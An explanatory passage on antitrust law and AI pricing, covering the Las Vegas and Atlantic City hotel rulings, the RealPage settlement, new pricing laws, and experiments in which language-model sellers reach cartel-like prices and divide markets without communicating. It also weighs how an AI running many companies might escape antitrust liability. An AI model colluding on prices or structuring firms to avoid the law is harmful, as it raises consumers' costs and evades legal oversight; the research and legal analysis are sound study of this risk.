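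He also doubted that the gap was large, since the Sherman and Clayton Acts always allow a challenge when one company buys another. That is a fair answer for Copperweld, which bought Regal, but a much weaker one for an AI that may never have bought a company, though merger law has its own definition of control.

The taxi case may offer a way around this problem. If the two stations were rivals before their owners handed pricing over to the AI, a court could treat the handover as the unlawful combination, as courts treated the exchange of shares in Standard Oil. But stations that people founded on the AI's instructions would never have competed, and they would be more like the suburban banks around Atlanta. No court has tested this reading, but under it an AI that starts new companies is safer from the law than one that takes over existing ones.

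If the companies count as separate firms, the ban on agreements applies, and whoever brings the case must prove an agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the casino hotel ruling, the Third Circuit repeated the usual requirement of a "meeting of minds" or a conscious commitment to a common scheme.

The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp doesn't think software changes this much. He notes that the Sherman Act requires an agreement but does not specify who must do the agreeing, so firms can conspire through a program's supplier without talking to one another. He counts cases in which the supplier controls the prices among the easy ones. But he holds that collusion by algorithm requires human participation, and that liability depends on what the humans agreed to do. On this view, two station owners who knowingly gave one system control of both their prices would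 presumably be liable. It is much harder to hold an owner liable who signs whatever arrives and doesn't know that the station across the road gets its prices from the same source. When copies of an AI act alike, there may be no agreement at all.

Companies that claim to be a single firm don't necessarily escape liability. An authority can plead in the alternative that they either conspired or are one dominant firm, and companies that have persuaded one court that they are a single firm will struggle to deny it in the next. European law can also find several separate firms dominant together. But pleading in the alternative covers both possibilities only where the companies' combined share of some market is large. A network with a small share of many markets could admit to being one firm and lose very little.

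### Counting firms with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Authorities that review mergers face the same counting problem in numerical form. They commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first firm's share in per cent, and so on. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. If ten petrol stations each have 10% of a town's sales and count as separate firms, the index is 10 × 10² = 1,000. If all ten count as one firm, it is 100² = 10,000, the highest possible value, even though the pumps, prices and drivers are the same.

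Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. The market would cross that line if an AI directed four of the ten stations and an authority counted those four as one firm, because the index would be 40² + 6 × 10² = 2,200. With three stations it would be 30² + 7 × 10² = 1,600. An authority that counted each registered name as a separate firm would get 1,000 in both cases.

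It would also get 1,000 for ten stations run by ten copies of one model. There is no better way to count them, because the copies belong to separate firms on either test. The index would stay at 1,000 even if the copies had learned to charge the monopoly price.

Counting companies in different markets as one firm does not change the index. If an AI directs a hundred companies, each with a 4% share of a different market, each company adds 4² = 16 points to the index in its market, whether the authority counts them as one firm or a hundred.

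## The casino hotel and RealPage cases: competitors using one pricing program

American courts have been hearing milder versions of the example in which one AI directs the petrol stations, with human managers still in charge. Competing hotels and competing landlords bought the same pricing program, and their customers complained that they had stopped competing. The courts had to decide whether the rivals had agreed with one another or had only hired the same adviser.

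### The hub, the spokes and the rim

Suppose three rival petrol stations each license a pricing program from the same supplier. Lawyers picture this as a wheel, with the supplier as the hub and the stations as the spokes. The arrangement is lawful so far, since rivals also share banks, accountants and electricity companies. It becomes a hub-and-spoke conspiracy if the stations also have an understanding with one another, called the rim, such as that each will charge what the program recommends as long as the others do.

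A plaintiff who proves a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves, has a much easier case. American courts treat price-fixing among competitors as unlawful "per se", which means they condemn it without asking whether prices rose or whether the firms had a good reason. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", where the two sides argue about the market, the harm and the benefits.

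An agreement among competitors can be quite loose and still be illegal. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cited a 1960 case in which an association of Californian car dealers sent its members a price list. The dealers didn't have to follow the list, but they had agreed to use it as a starting point, and the court upheld the association's conviction.

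Competitors seldom put an agreement in writing, so plaintiffs usually have to infer one from what the firms did. Because tacit collusion also produces matching prices, plaintiffs need additional evidence, which American courts call "plus factors". The Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, recognises at least three: a motive to fix prices, conduct that would make no sense for a firm in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances.

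In a market with few sellers, motive and unusual conduct are weak evidence of an agreement, because firms that collude tacitly show both. The Third Circuit accepts this, so it relies largely on evidence that rivals exchanged information or promises. They could make such an exchange through a pricing program that collects data from all of them.

### Las Vegas: separate licences for the same software

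Cendyn, a technology company, licenses a program called GuestRev that recommends hotel room rates. Caesars, Wynn, Treasure Island and two other operators on the Las Vegas Strip all used it, and they signed up at various times from 2004 onwards. According to the hotel guests who sued them, each hotel gave the program its own prices and bookings and received recommended rates at least once a day. A linked tool added competitors' publicly advertised prices. A hotel could have the recommended rates sent straight into its own system, and staff needed special permission to override them. Cendyn advertised that hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations.

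The guests first alleged that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the program and follow it. The trial judge found no facts to support such an agreement, and the guests dropped the claim on appeal. They argued instead that the hotels' separate licences, taken together, had raised prices on the Strip.

The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in August 2025. It appears to have treated each licence as an ordinary sales contract. The hotel had to pay and Cendyn had to supply the software, but the hotel remained free to set its own rates. The judges compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels what guests want. The hotels then have the same information, but each can still gain by outcompeting the others. The 90% figure made no difference, since a hotel may follow advice simply because it trusts the advice.

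This comparison describes the licences accurately but somewhat understates the software's role. Managers who read a research report still have to work out a price, whereas GuestRev gives them one. If they accept nine in ten of its prices, the program makes most of the pricing decisions, and whether the hotels undercut each other depends largely on how it responds to a rival's price.

Two footnotes limit the ruling. In one, the judges wrote that their analysis might be different if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential data among its clients, which the guests had not alleged. In the other, they left open whether a firm restrains trade by letting a third party make binding pricing decisions for it. Central direction would raise much the same question, since the owners of the hundred AI-run companies sign whatever the AI sends them.

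The American Antitrust Institute, which had supported the guests, urged the full court to rehear the case. Its *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025) describes a program that used the hotels' private data to make recommendations that left rooms empty and drove up prices. The ruling stood, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused to review it on 20 April 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). That refusal does not endorse the ruling's reasoning, and the ruling does not bind courts outside the western states.

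### Atlantic City: the same software, with a rim

Cendyn also supplied its pricing program to casino hotels in Atlantic City, New Jersey. Guests sued Cendyn and the companies behind five hotels: Caesars, Harrah's, Tropicana, Borgata and Hard Rock. Caesars Entertainment runs three of the five, and under *Copperweld* it can't conspire with its wholly owned subsidiaries, so the alleged agreement among competitors has to link only three corporate groups. A trial judge dismissed the case in September 2024, largely following the trial court in the Las Vegas case. The Third Circuit reversed on 29 July 2026. Arnold & Porter calls it the first federal appeals court to let a claim of price-fixing by algorithm past a motion to dismiss.

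On such a motion, judges assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and ask whether those allegations make an unlawful agreement plausible. The guests have not yet proved their account of what the hotels did.

In that account, Cendyn's software connects directly to each hotel's pricing and booking systems and continuously collects current, private data. It analyses this alongside the same kind of data from competing hotels and other information about supply and demand. Several times a day, it calculates an "optimal" rate for each hotel and uploads it to that hotel's system. The hotels accept its recommendations 90% of the time. They can override a rate, but Cendyn tells them to do so only in "need and extreme circumstances" and scores each hotel on how often it does.

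The guests rely on state gaming figures to show the effect. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8%, while their room revenue rose by about 22%. By 2019, average daily rates had risen by $15 to $60, depending on the hotel, except at Hard Rock, where they showed no clear trend. In 2022, the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them.

These figures are consistent with a cartel but don't prove one. Hard Rock opened in 2018, and the rooms it added could alone have left more of the city's rooms empty. American consumer prices also rose by about 14% between 2019 and 2022, so much of the later increase may be inflation.

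The Third Circuit found parallel conduct in the hotels' continued use of the software and in their rates rising together as their occupancy fell. The hotels argued that a joint plan was unlikely because they had signed up over a period of fourteen years. The judges replied that the guests did not claim the conspiracy began when the hotels signed their licences. Such software adapts as competitors supply it with more data, so collusion could have begun long after the first hotel joined.

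The guests also alleged plus factors. The hotels had a motive, because they had struggled with debt and weak cash flow for years after the 2008 recession. They also seemed to act against their own interests. Casino hotels make most of their money from gambling, and the Atlantic City hotels had traditionally sold rooms cheaply to attract gamblers. A hotel with empty rooms had a strong reason to cut its rates, but the hotels mostly kept to Cendyn's recommendations. The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation other than collusion.

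Another possible explanation is that the program maximised profit from rooms and took no account of gambling. Such a program would charge more and leave rooms empty even if no rival used it. The Las Vegas guests had complained of a similar shift from filling rooms to maximising profit, and the Ninth Circuit saw nothing anticompetitive in it. But a casino would presumably notice that it was losing gamblers and adjust the program.

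The evidence about information sharing is stronger. The guests allege that each hotel knew its recommended rates drew on its competitors' private data and that its competitors understood this too. In a trade publication, a former Cendyn executive had encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce. A hotel that lets its rivals benefit from data on its current prices and bookings presumably expects something in return. The trial judge had wanted more detail about how the algorithm passed information between hotels, but the appeals judges thought it unreasonable to expect that detail before the guests had seen any of Cendyn's documents.

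The hotels' power to override the recommended rates was not a defense either. Under an old rule, competitors who agree on a price have fixed it, even if they don't always charge it. The judges acknowledged that a claim might well fail if the hotels had routinely departed from the recommendations.

### How the judges reasoned about AI

The Third Circuit treated AI mainly as a solution to the practical problems of running a cartel. Cartel members have to settle on a price and catch anyone who cheats. Both tasks used to require communication that left traces or went wrong. A shared program can coordinate prices and watch for deviations in real time, without the members having to speak to one another.

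The judges borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law. She imagined "a guy named Bob" who collects confidential pricing information from every firm in a market and tells them all what to charge. Under her test, if it is illegal for Bob to do this, it is probably also illegal to use an algorithm to do it.

The ruling is more cautious than the Bob test might suggest. The judges wrote that pricing algorithms are not wrong in themselves and that they were drawing no conclusions about how Cendyn's software works. They also cited research by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker suggesting that algorithms can make collusion harder to sustain, because better demand forecasts make each firm more tempted to undercut its rivals when customers will pay high prices.

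Arnold & Porter thinks the two appeals rulings are largely compatible, because the New Jersey guests alleged both an agreement among the hotels and pooled data, while the Las Vegas guests dropped their claim of such an agreement and never alleged pooling. That seems right as a matter of law. But Cendyn licensed the same software in both cities, so unless the versions differed, it pools hotels' private data in both cities or in neither. So far the difference between the rulings comes from what the lawyers alleged. The New Jersey case now goes back to the trial court, where the guests will need evidence of how the program works.

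### RealPage and the landlords' data

The largest American dispute over a shared pricing program concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage estimates that it has at least 80% of the market for such software, according to the amended complaint in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). Together with a group of states, the Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024. It added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025.

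The department alleged that landlords sent RealPage private data every night, including the rent on each signed lease after discounts, the length of the lease, and how many people had visited or applied. RealPage combined the data from competing landlords and used it both to train the models that predict supply and demand and to recommend rents for particular apartments. RealPage told one landlord that competitors' data could reveal an opportunity to raise a rent by $50 instead of $10.

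The department had better evidence of what the landlords knew than the hotel guests have so far. A revenue management director at the landlord Greystar testified that, as she understood it, her company and its competitors had agreed with RealPage to pool their data. A RealPage executive had said that landlords would "likely move in unison versus against each other" if enough of them used the software.

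Based on this, the department alleged that RealPage and the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share private information, and that they had agreed to use software that they knew would align their prices. It also alleged that RealPage had monopolised the market for rent-setting software, because an honest competitor could not match RealPage without the landlords' private data.

The claim about aligned prices rested on each landlord's own contract with RealPage, so it looks similar to the argument about separate licences that failed in *Gibson*. But the department could also point to pooled data and to evidence that the parties knew what the software was for. The claim against RealPage never went to trial because the company settled with the department.

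### The November 2025 settlement

The settlement sets separate rules for pricing apartments and training the models. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that when the software prices an apartment, RealPage may not use private data from other owners' properties, with narrow exceptions. For example, if a building has less than two years of records and its owner has no other comparable building, RealPage may use data from a building in another metropolitan area.

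RealPage may train its models on other landlords' private data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from a lease still in force. RealPage may treat a lease as over after 16 months, since only about 7% of American leases run for more than a year. The models also must not learn local patterns from private data. RealPage's three existing models may distinguish between states, but any new model must treat the whole country alike.

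The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) still allows landlords to accept recommended rents automatically. Each landlord must set its own limits for this feature, including the largest rise or fall in rent it will accept without review. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations or make it harder to reject them. The department had complained that the software never recommended rents below a certain floor but would exceed the matching ceiling. RealPage must now let landlords allow recommendations to fall as far below the floor as they can rise above the ceiling.

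RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to follow the terms without waiting for the judge's approval, although it had 180 days to make most of the changes. A monitor will check its compliance for three years, and the department may inspect its code. The judgment expires after seven years, or after four if the department decides it is no longer necessary.

These terms address the data much more thoroughly than they address competitors' use of the same program. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) asks how they stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules, and how much information about competitors a landlord may itself enter into the software. Two landlords could still use the same formula to set rents, fed with each landlord's own records and the asking rents that anyone can find online.

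### Where the rent cases stand

The federal case has since narrowed. The Justice Department's list of court filings, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*, shows proposed settlements with the landlords Cortland in January 2025, Greystar that August and LivCor that December. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) records another with the landlord Willow Bridge in July 2026.

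The states are also pursuing their own claims. LivCor, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine of them $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. The terms are in the *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal with Prejudice* (2026), which the parties filed in June in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina.

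RealPage argued that its federal settlement had made the states' case against it pointless. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the states asked the court to reject this argument. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, a federal court allowed a coalition of states to proceed against RealPage and three landlords.

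Other governments have brought separate cases. The District of Columbia settled with two more landlords for $9.3 million (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*), and Kentucky settled with Greystar (Law360, *Greystar Settles Out Of Kentucky's RealPage Antitrust Case*).

Renters have secured the most money. Their class action covers people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settlement fund is $359,925,000, and the settling companies deny wrongdoing (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). In November, Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court had approved the settlement.

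The settlements have changed how landlords and RealPage do business, but they set no precedent. No court has yet decided at trial whether the landlords who used RealPage's software broke the law.

### The threat of criminal charges

The Justice Department considered criminal charges over rent-setting software but chose a civil case, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools*. The law firm adds that no court has tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms. A 2015 prosecution involving them ended in a plea deal.

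Daniel Glad, the department's head of criminal antitrust enforcement, has made clear that charges remain possible. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech he gave in May 2026, he called the rim "the hinge" of these cases. In his view, firms risk criminal enforcement if they contribute private data to a system knowing that it will help to set their competitors' prices. The government would still have to prove their agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

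Glad also considered a large language model as the hub. He noted that most AI providers train their models on what users type in, unless the users opt out. Two competitors that gave their confidential figures to the same chatbot could therefore create a hub that nobody had designed for the purpose. Each would still need to know about the other's part in it. He said that intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system."

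Glad returned to the subject in September 2026, after the Atlantic City ruling. Morrison Foerster reports that he was careful not to overstate the decision, which came in a private civil case that had not got beyond the complaint. He advised companies to know what data goes into their pricing tools, where the results go, and whether anyone pools competitors' private information.

### New laws on pricing software

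State legislators have tried to make these cases easier to win, but they disagree about whether a plaintiff should still have to prove an agreement.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. The data need not be private. The law bans using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, but a conspiracy still requires an agreement, so this ban adds little to the older law.

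AB 325 also forbids anyone who uses or distributes a common pricing algorithm from coercing another person into adopting its recommended price. This rule requires proof of coercion but not of an agreement among competitors. The law also makes it easier to start a case. A plaintiff under California's antitrust statute must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

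New York went further, though only for housing. A law the governor signed in October 2025 bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that collects and processes data from two or more landlords. The law treats their use of the software as collusion, so nobody has to prove a separate agreement between the landlords. It also prohibits software companies from facilitating an agreement not to compete, and counts operating such software as facilitation.

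RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the New York law. It argues that the First Amendment protects rent recommendations as speech, and objects that the law covers recommendations based on public data. The objection has some merit, because a landlord who reads competitors' advertisements and uses them to set a rent has done nothing wrong. But if New York had exempted public data, a supplier could have kept recommending rents to most of the landlords in a city, using the rents they advertise.

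The federal bills take similar approaches. The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, which Senator Amy Klobuchar reintroduced in January 2025, would let courts presume an agreement when competitors share sensitive information through a pricing algorithm. It would also ban pricing algorithms that use competitors' private data, whether or not there was an agreement. A bill on rental housing, which Senators Ron Wyden and Peter Welch first introduced in 2024, would make it unlawful for landlords to hire a company that coordinates rents and supply among them. A landlord's contract with that company would be enough, so a plaintiff would not have to prove that the landlords agreed with one another.

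### When nobody pools private data

Existing American law can therefore reach a shared supplier that pools competitors' private data and uses it to recommend their prices, at least if the competitors know this. Without the pooling, a plaintiff has to show in some other way that the competitors agreed with each other, for example by proving that they met and agreed to follow the program. If there was no such agreement, the licences are probably lawful, even if every firm in the market has one and prices have gone up.

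The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the hotels, asked the Third Circuit whether petrol stations would break the law by using spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas. The judges replied that the guests had alleged much more than that, and evidently did not want to rule that using such spreadsheets was illegal.

But private data matters less in some markets than in others. A landlord doesn't normally know what the tenants next door actually pay after discounts, and a hotel doesn't know how many rooms its competitor has left, but petrol stations display their prices on signs. A program that prices petrol for several competing stations could get much of the data it needs from those signs. *Gibson* suggests that the stations could lawfully use it if each had bought it independently. California's law would cover the program, since the signs are competitors' data, but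 a plaintiff would still have to prove an agreement or coercion.

An AI that directs several companies differs from these programs because it pools the companies' data automatically, since it has all their private records. The companies also accept about 100% of its prices, compared with 90% in Atlantic City. The RealPage settlement would prohibit much of this if its terms applied to the AI. Under those terms, two properties have the same owner only if the same "person" owns or controls them, and a person is a human being, a company or another legal body. An AI is none of these, so its companies would count as competitors and could not use each other's current data.

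The Atlantic City guests allege that each hotel knew its competitors used the same software and relied on them to follow it. A case against the owners lacks this element of knowledge, because an owner who signs whatever they are sent knows much less. New York's standard of reckless disregard might cover an owner who deliberately avoided finding out, but it applies only to rents.

Pricing by separate copies of one model that exchange no data is even less like the conduct in these cases. The developer supplies all the copies, but it may never see the prices they set or the records they use, so it would not act as a hub, as Cendyn allegedly did. The copies could also arrive at the same high price without the owners knowing which model their competitors use.

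## Pricing experiments with language models: coordination without an agreement

The casino hotels allegedly exchanged data through their pricing program. Companies run by separate copies of one model might charge as much as a cartel would even if the copies exchange no data. Researchers have been testing this since 2024 by having language models set prices against each other in simulated markets.

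### How the experiments measure collusion

Most of the experiments use the same game. Two or more sellers set prices at the same time in each round, and a formula determines how much each one sells. A seller that charges less than its rivals takes some of their customers, and if all prices rise, some customers buy nothing. After each round, a seller learns how much it sold and earned, and usually what its rivals charged. It never sees the formula and cannot send messages. Its instructions are typically to earn the highest possible profit over the long run, with no mention of cooperation.

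The experimenters do know the formula, so they can calculate two benchmarks. At the competitive price, no seller could earn more by changing its own price alone. At the monopoly price, the sellers' combined profit is as high as it can be. Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, used a version with two sellers in which each unit costs $1. The competitive price is $1.47, and each seller then earns $22.30 a round. At the monopoly price of about $1.92, each earns $33.75. Economists report what share of the extra monopoly profit the sellers captured:

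share of monopoly gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Two copies of a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek's R1 charged an average price of $1.67 and earned an average of $27.36 each. They captured 44% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made ((27.36 − 22.30) ÷ (33.75 − 22.30) = 0.44).

A low share can result from low prices, or from prices so far above a monopolist's that customers leave, so both the price and the profit are worth checking.

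Emilio Calvano and colleagues made this game the standard test in 2020. Their sellers were Q-learning programs, which start by choosing prices more or less at random and learn by trial and error which are most profitable. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival that undercut them. Few firms would want such a program, since it sets bad prices while it is learning. Language models removed that obstacle because they start with some knowledge of business. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put OpenAI's GPT-4 into the same market for 300 rounds, and prices soon rose above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how much they rose.

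### Sellers that differ in patience or data

In those two studies, all the sellers in a market ran the same kind of program. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines whether collusion survives when the sellers differ.

Their theory starts from the temptation to cheat, which the two-seller market above illustrates. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price until one cuts to about $1.66. That seller earns about $41.20 in that round, roughly $7.40 more than if it had held its price. If its rival responds by charging the competitive price for ever, it earns $11.45 less in every later round than it would have by colluding. The cut is unprofitable if the seller values a dollar in the next round at more than about 39 cents today, since 7.4 ÷ (7.4 + 11.45) ≈ 0.39. If the rival would notice only one cut in four, the seller needs to be more patient, and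 the figure rises to about 72 cents. Collusion holds only if every seller is patient enough, so one impatient or badly informed seller can cause it to break down.

The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Keppo and colleagues used a mid-sized open model from the same DeepSeek family and ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. Two patient agents settled on about $1.80 every time, 22% above the competitive price. Two impatient agents, told to consider only the current round, charged the competitive price. When a patient agent faced an impatient one, prices ended up 10% above the competitive level. When both were patient but only one could see the other's past prices, prices ended up 7% above it. In one such run, the agent that couldn't see its rival's past prices stayed at $1.60 whatever the rival did, and the rival eventually stopped trying to raise prices and undercut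 it.

These results are less reassuring than they look, because a newer model behaved differently. Keppo and colleagues repeated the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, running each one five times. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 36% when the agents were unequally patient and to 42% when they had unequal data. Both differences lowered prices, as before, but the monopoly price in this market is only about 31% above the competitive one, so customers would have been better off with a monopolist in all three cases.

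The evidence on the number of sellers has a similar weakness. Three patient agents settled on $2.00 and four on $1.63, while five had not settled after 1,000 rounds and ended at about $1.51. Keppo and colleagues report these prices as 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level, but they measure all of them against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises, and for four sellers in what appears to be the same market it is $1.33. Measured against that price, four agents charged a markup of about 23%, at least as large as the markup two agents charged.

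### One model or several

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, compared markets where all four sellers ran the same model with markets that mixed models. The same-model markets matter most for the question of whether copies act alike. The models were the cheapest that Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek offered in September 2026. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The table gives averages for the last 50 rounds, when the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. A run counts as settled if prices changed in no more than five of those 50 rounds.

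| Sellers | Share of monopoly gain | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
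| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The four GPT sellers earned less than they would have under competition, but they weren't competing. Their prices drifted for all 200 rounds, and in 14 runs they ended far above the monopoly price. The agents' written plans contained only a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices, with no calculation of profit, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last.

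Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The mixed markets captured 31% of the monopoly gain on average and the single-model markets 40%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The effect seemed to depend on which models were present. Gemini always opened at the highest price, and after about 30 rounds both Gemini and Claude nearly stopped changing their prices, so market prices tended to stay where they were. Markets with Gemini therefore settled at high prices. The individual comparisons are weak evidence, because none of Lee's seven passes the main statistical test once it is adjusted for the number of comparisons. The clearest drop came in the market with one seller of each model, where half the runs ended near the competitive level.

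The sellers that pushed prices up also earned less than those that followed. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent difference shifted about a quarter of the monopoly gain from the Gemini sellers to the DeepSeek sellers. The shift continued round after round because a settled Gemini seller responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. Lee points out that this makes blame hard to assign, since a court looking for the firm that gained most would find one that had only followed another's price increase.

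### The same model, used differently

The outcome depends on what information a firm gives its model and how often the model sets a price, as well as on which model the firm chooses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using language models in a harsher market, where all the customers go to the cheapest seller.

In one version, each agent set a new price every round and had access to the full record of past prices, including its rival's. Two such agents kept prices so high that consumers got only 15% of the total gains from trade. In the other version, the agent chose a set of probabilities for different prices once every 25 or 50 rounds, using a summary of its own results and with no access to its rival's prices. Consumers then got 95% of the gains.

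Bichler and colleagues tested the changes one at a time, in the milder market of the earlier experiments, to find out which mattered. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made almost no difference. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full record with a summary each cut the price increase roughly in half. But in one mixed market, an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, and raised its own prices as its rival did.

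People also use language models to choose a pricing rule, which then runs on its own. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) gave human sellers and language models the same set of rules to choose from. It reports that the Chinese model GLM-5, with its reasoning switched on, produced the highest prices of any group, human or machine.

### High prices that nobody enforces

Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers enforce by punishing anyone who undercuts. Most of the experiments measure only prices and profits, so they can't show whether sellers would punish a price cut. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested for punishment by copying a running market and forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price, usually by 10%. They then compared the other seller's response with what it did in the original market.

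The researchers used the test on small models they had trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for profitable choices. The results depended on the rival each model trained against. A model trained against copies of itself ignored its rival and learned to add a fixed amount to its cost, which happened to give roughly the competitive price. A model trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to charge twice its cost and never to undercut. A model trained against a rival that kept cheating learned to match every cut.

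Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The copies that had learned not to undercut charged twice their cost and made cartel profits, but a seller that cut its price by 10% did not lose money by doing so. The copies that had learned to match cuts often charged the same price and made the same profits, so an observer who saw only prices and profits could not have told the two kinds of pair apart. In four of nine training runs, however, the 10% cut lost money against the copies that had learned to match, though only narrowly in two of those runs.

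Of nine models given instructions but not this training, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 clearly punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Many others seemed to follow habits that had little to do with the market. When Tran and Yu multiplied all money amounts by ten, which should change nothing, six of seven tests with open models gave a different result relative to the competitive and monopoly prices. Many agents wrote about price wars in their notes, but only GPT-5.2 ever started one.

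This undercuts Riemer and colleagues' claim that sellers can earn more than competitive profits only by colluding. Two sellers that both charge twice their cost out of habit can also earn such profits. Customers pay the same either way, but a remedy aimed at punishment would not change the habit.

### Dividing the market

Firms can also collude by dividing markets between them. In 2024 Lin and colleagues set up two firms run by language models. Both firms could make the same two products, but each had lower costs for a different one. Each firm gradually withdrew from the product that the other made more cheaply, although they had no way to communicate.

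In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment 90 times under each set of rules, using three newer models in same-model and mixed pairs. With no rules against collusion, half the runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the agents' instructions had no reliable effect. When a separate program monitored the market for signs of coordination and imposed penalties from a published list, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. According to Lee's summary, pairs of different models divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model.

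Firms normally do well by specialising in what they make cheaply, so some of this specialisation may not be collusion. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) provides cleaner evidence that language-model agents hold back output. In that study, firms chose how much of a single product to make and how much to invest in cutting costs. The agents invested about the right amount but produced too little, which sometimes drove the price to double the competitive level, though the abstract gives the figure as 200% above that level, which would be triple. The same agents produced close to the best amount when their opponents played a fixed competitive strategy, so they were evidently able to compete.

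### Why copies may choose alike

Rivals that collude tacitly have to find a common price and guess how the others will react to a change. Both tasks are easier for copies of one model, which gives us reason to expect them to coordinate without contact. Because the copies had the same training, they may settle on the same number when the situation doesn't favor any particular one. They also reason in similar ways, so the same market news should move their prices in the same direction. And to guess what a rival will do, a copy can work out what it would do in the rival's place.

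Lee's opening prices are the best evidence that shared training can coordinate sellers. Agents have no price history in the first round, yet Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 all 220 times, and Claude sellers opened at exactly 2.50 all 220 times. The models generate text partly at random, so these prices could have varied, as the GPT and DeepSeek sellers' prices did. People in a cartel would normally have to talk to settle on exactly the same price. But matching prices didn't always help the sellers. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00 and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

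But copies can also fail to coordinate. Four copies of GPT never settled on a price in Lee's markets, and half of the all-DeepSeek runs fell to the competitive level through a series of one-cent cuts. In two of Tran and Yu's nine training runs against the cheating rival, copies of the resulting model undercut each other in a price war. Sellers also don't need to be copies to coordinate. Gemini and Claude did better together than either did alone, and a very simple rival can evidently be as predictable as a copy. In one run by Bichler and colleagues, a language model faced a simple program that raised its price after every sale and lowered it after every round without one. From the third round the model matched the program's price, which counted as a sale, and the two rose together to the highest price the game allowed by round 21.

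The idea that a copy can reason from its own choice to its rival's has the least support. An agent that assumed its rival would always choose the same price would charge the monopoly price even in a one-round game, because it would see no way to undercut. Keppo and colleagues' impatient agents, which were copies of one model and cared only about the current round, charged the competitive price. But neither Keppo and colleagues nor Lee told the agents that their rival was a copy, which an AI running many companies through copies of itself would presumably know.

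### What simulated markets leave out

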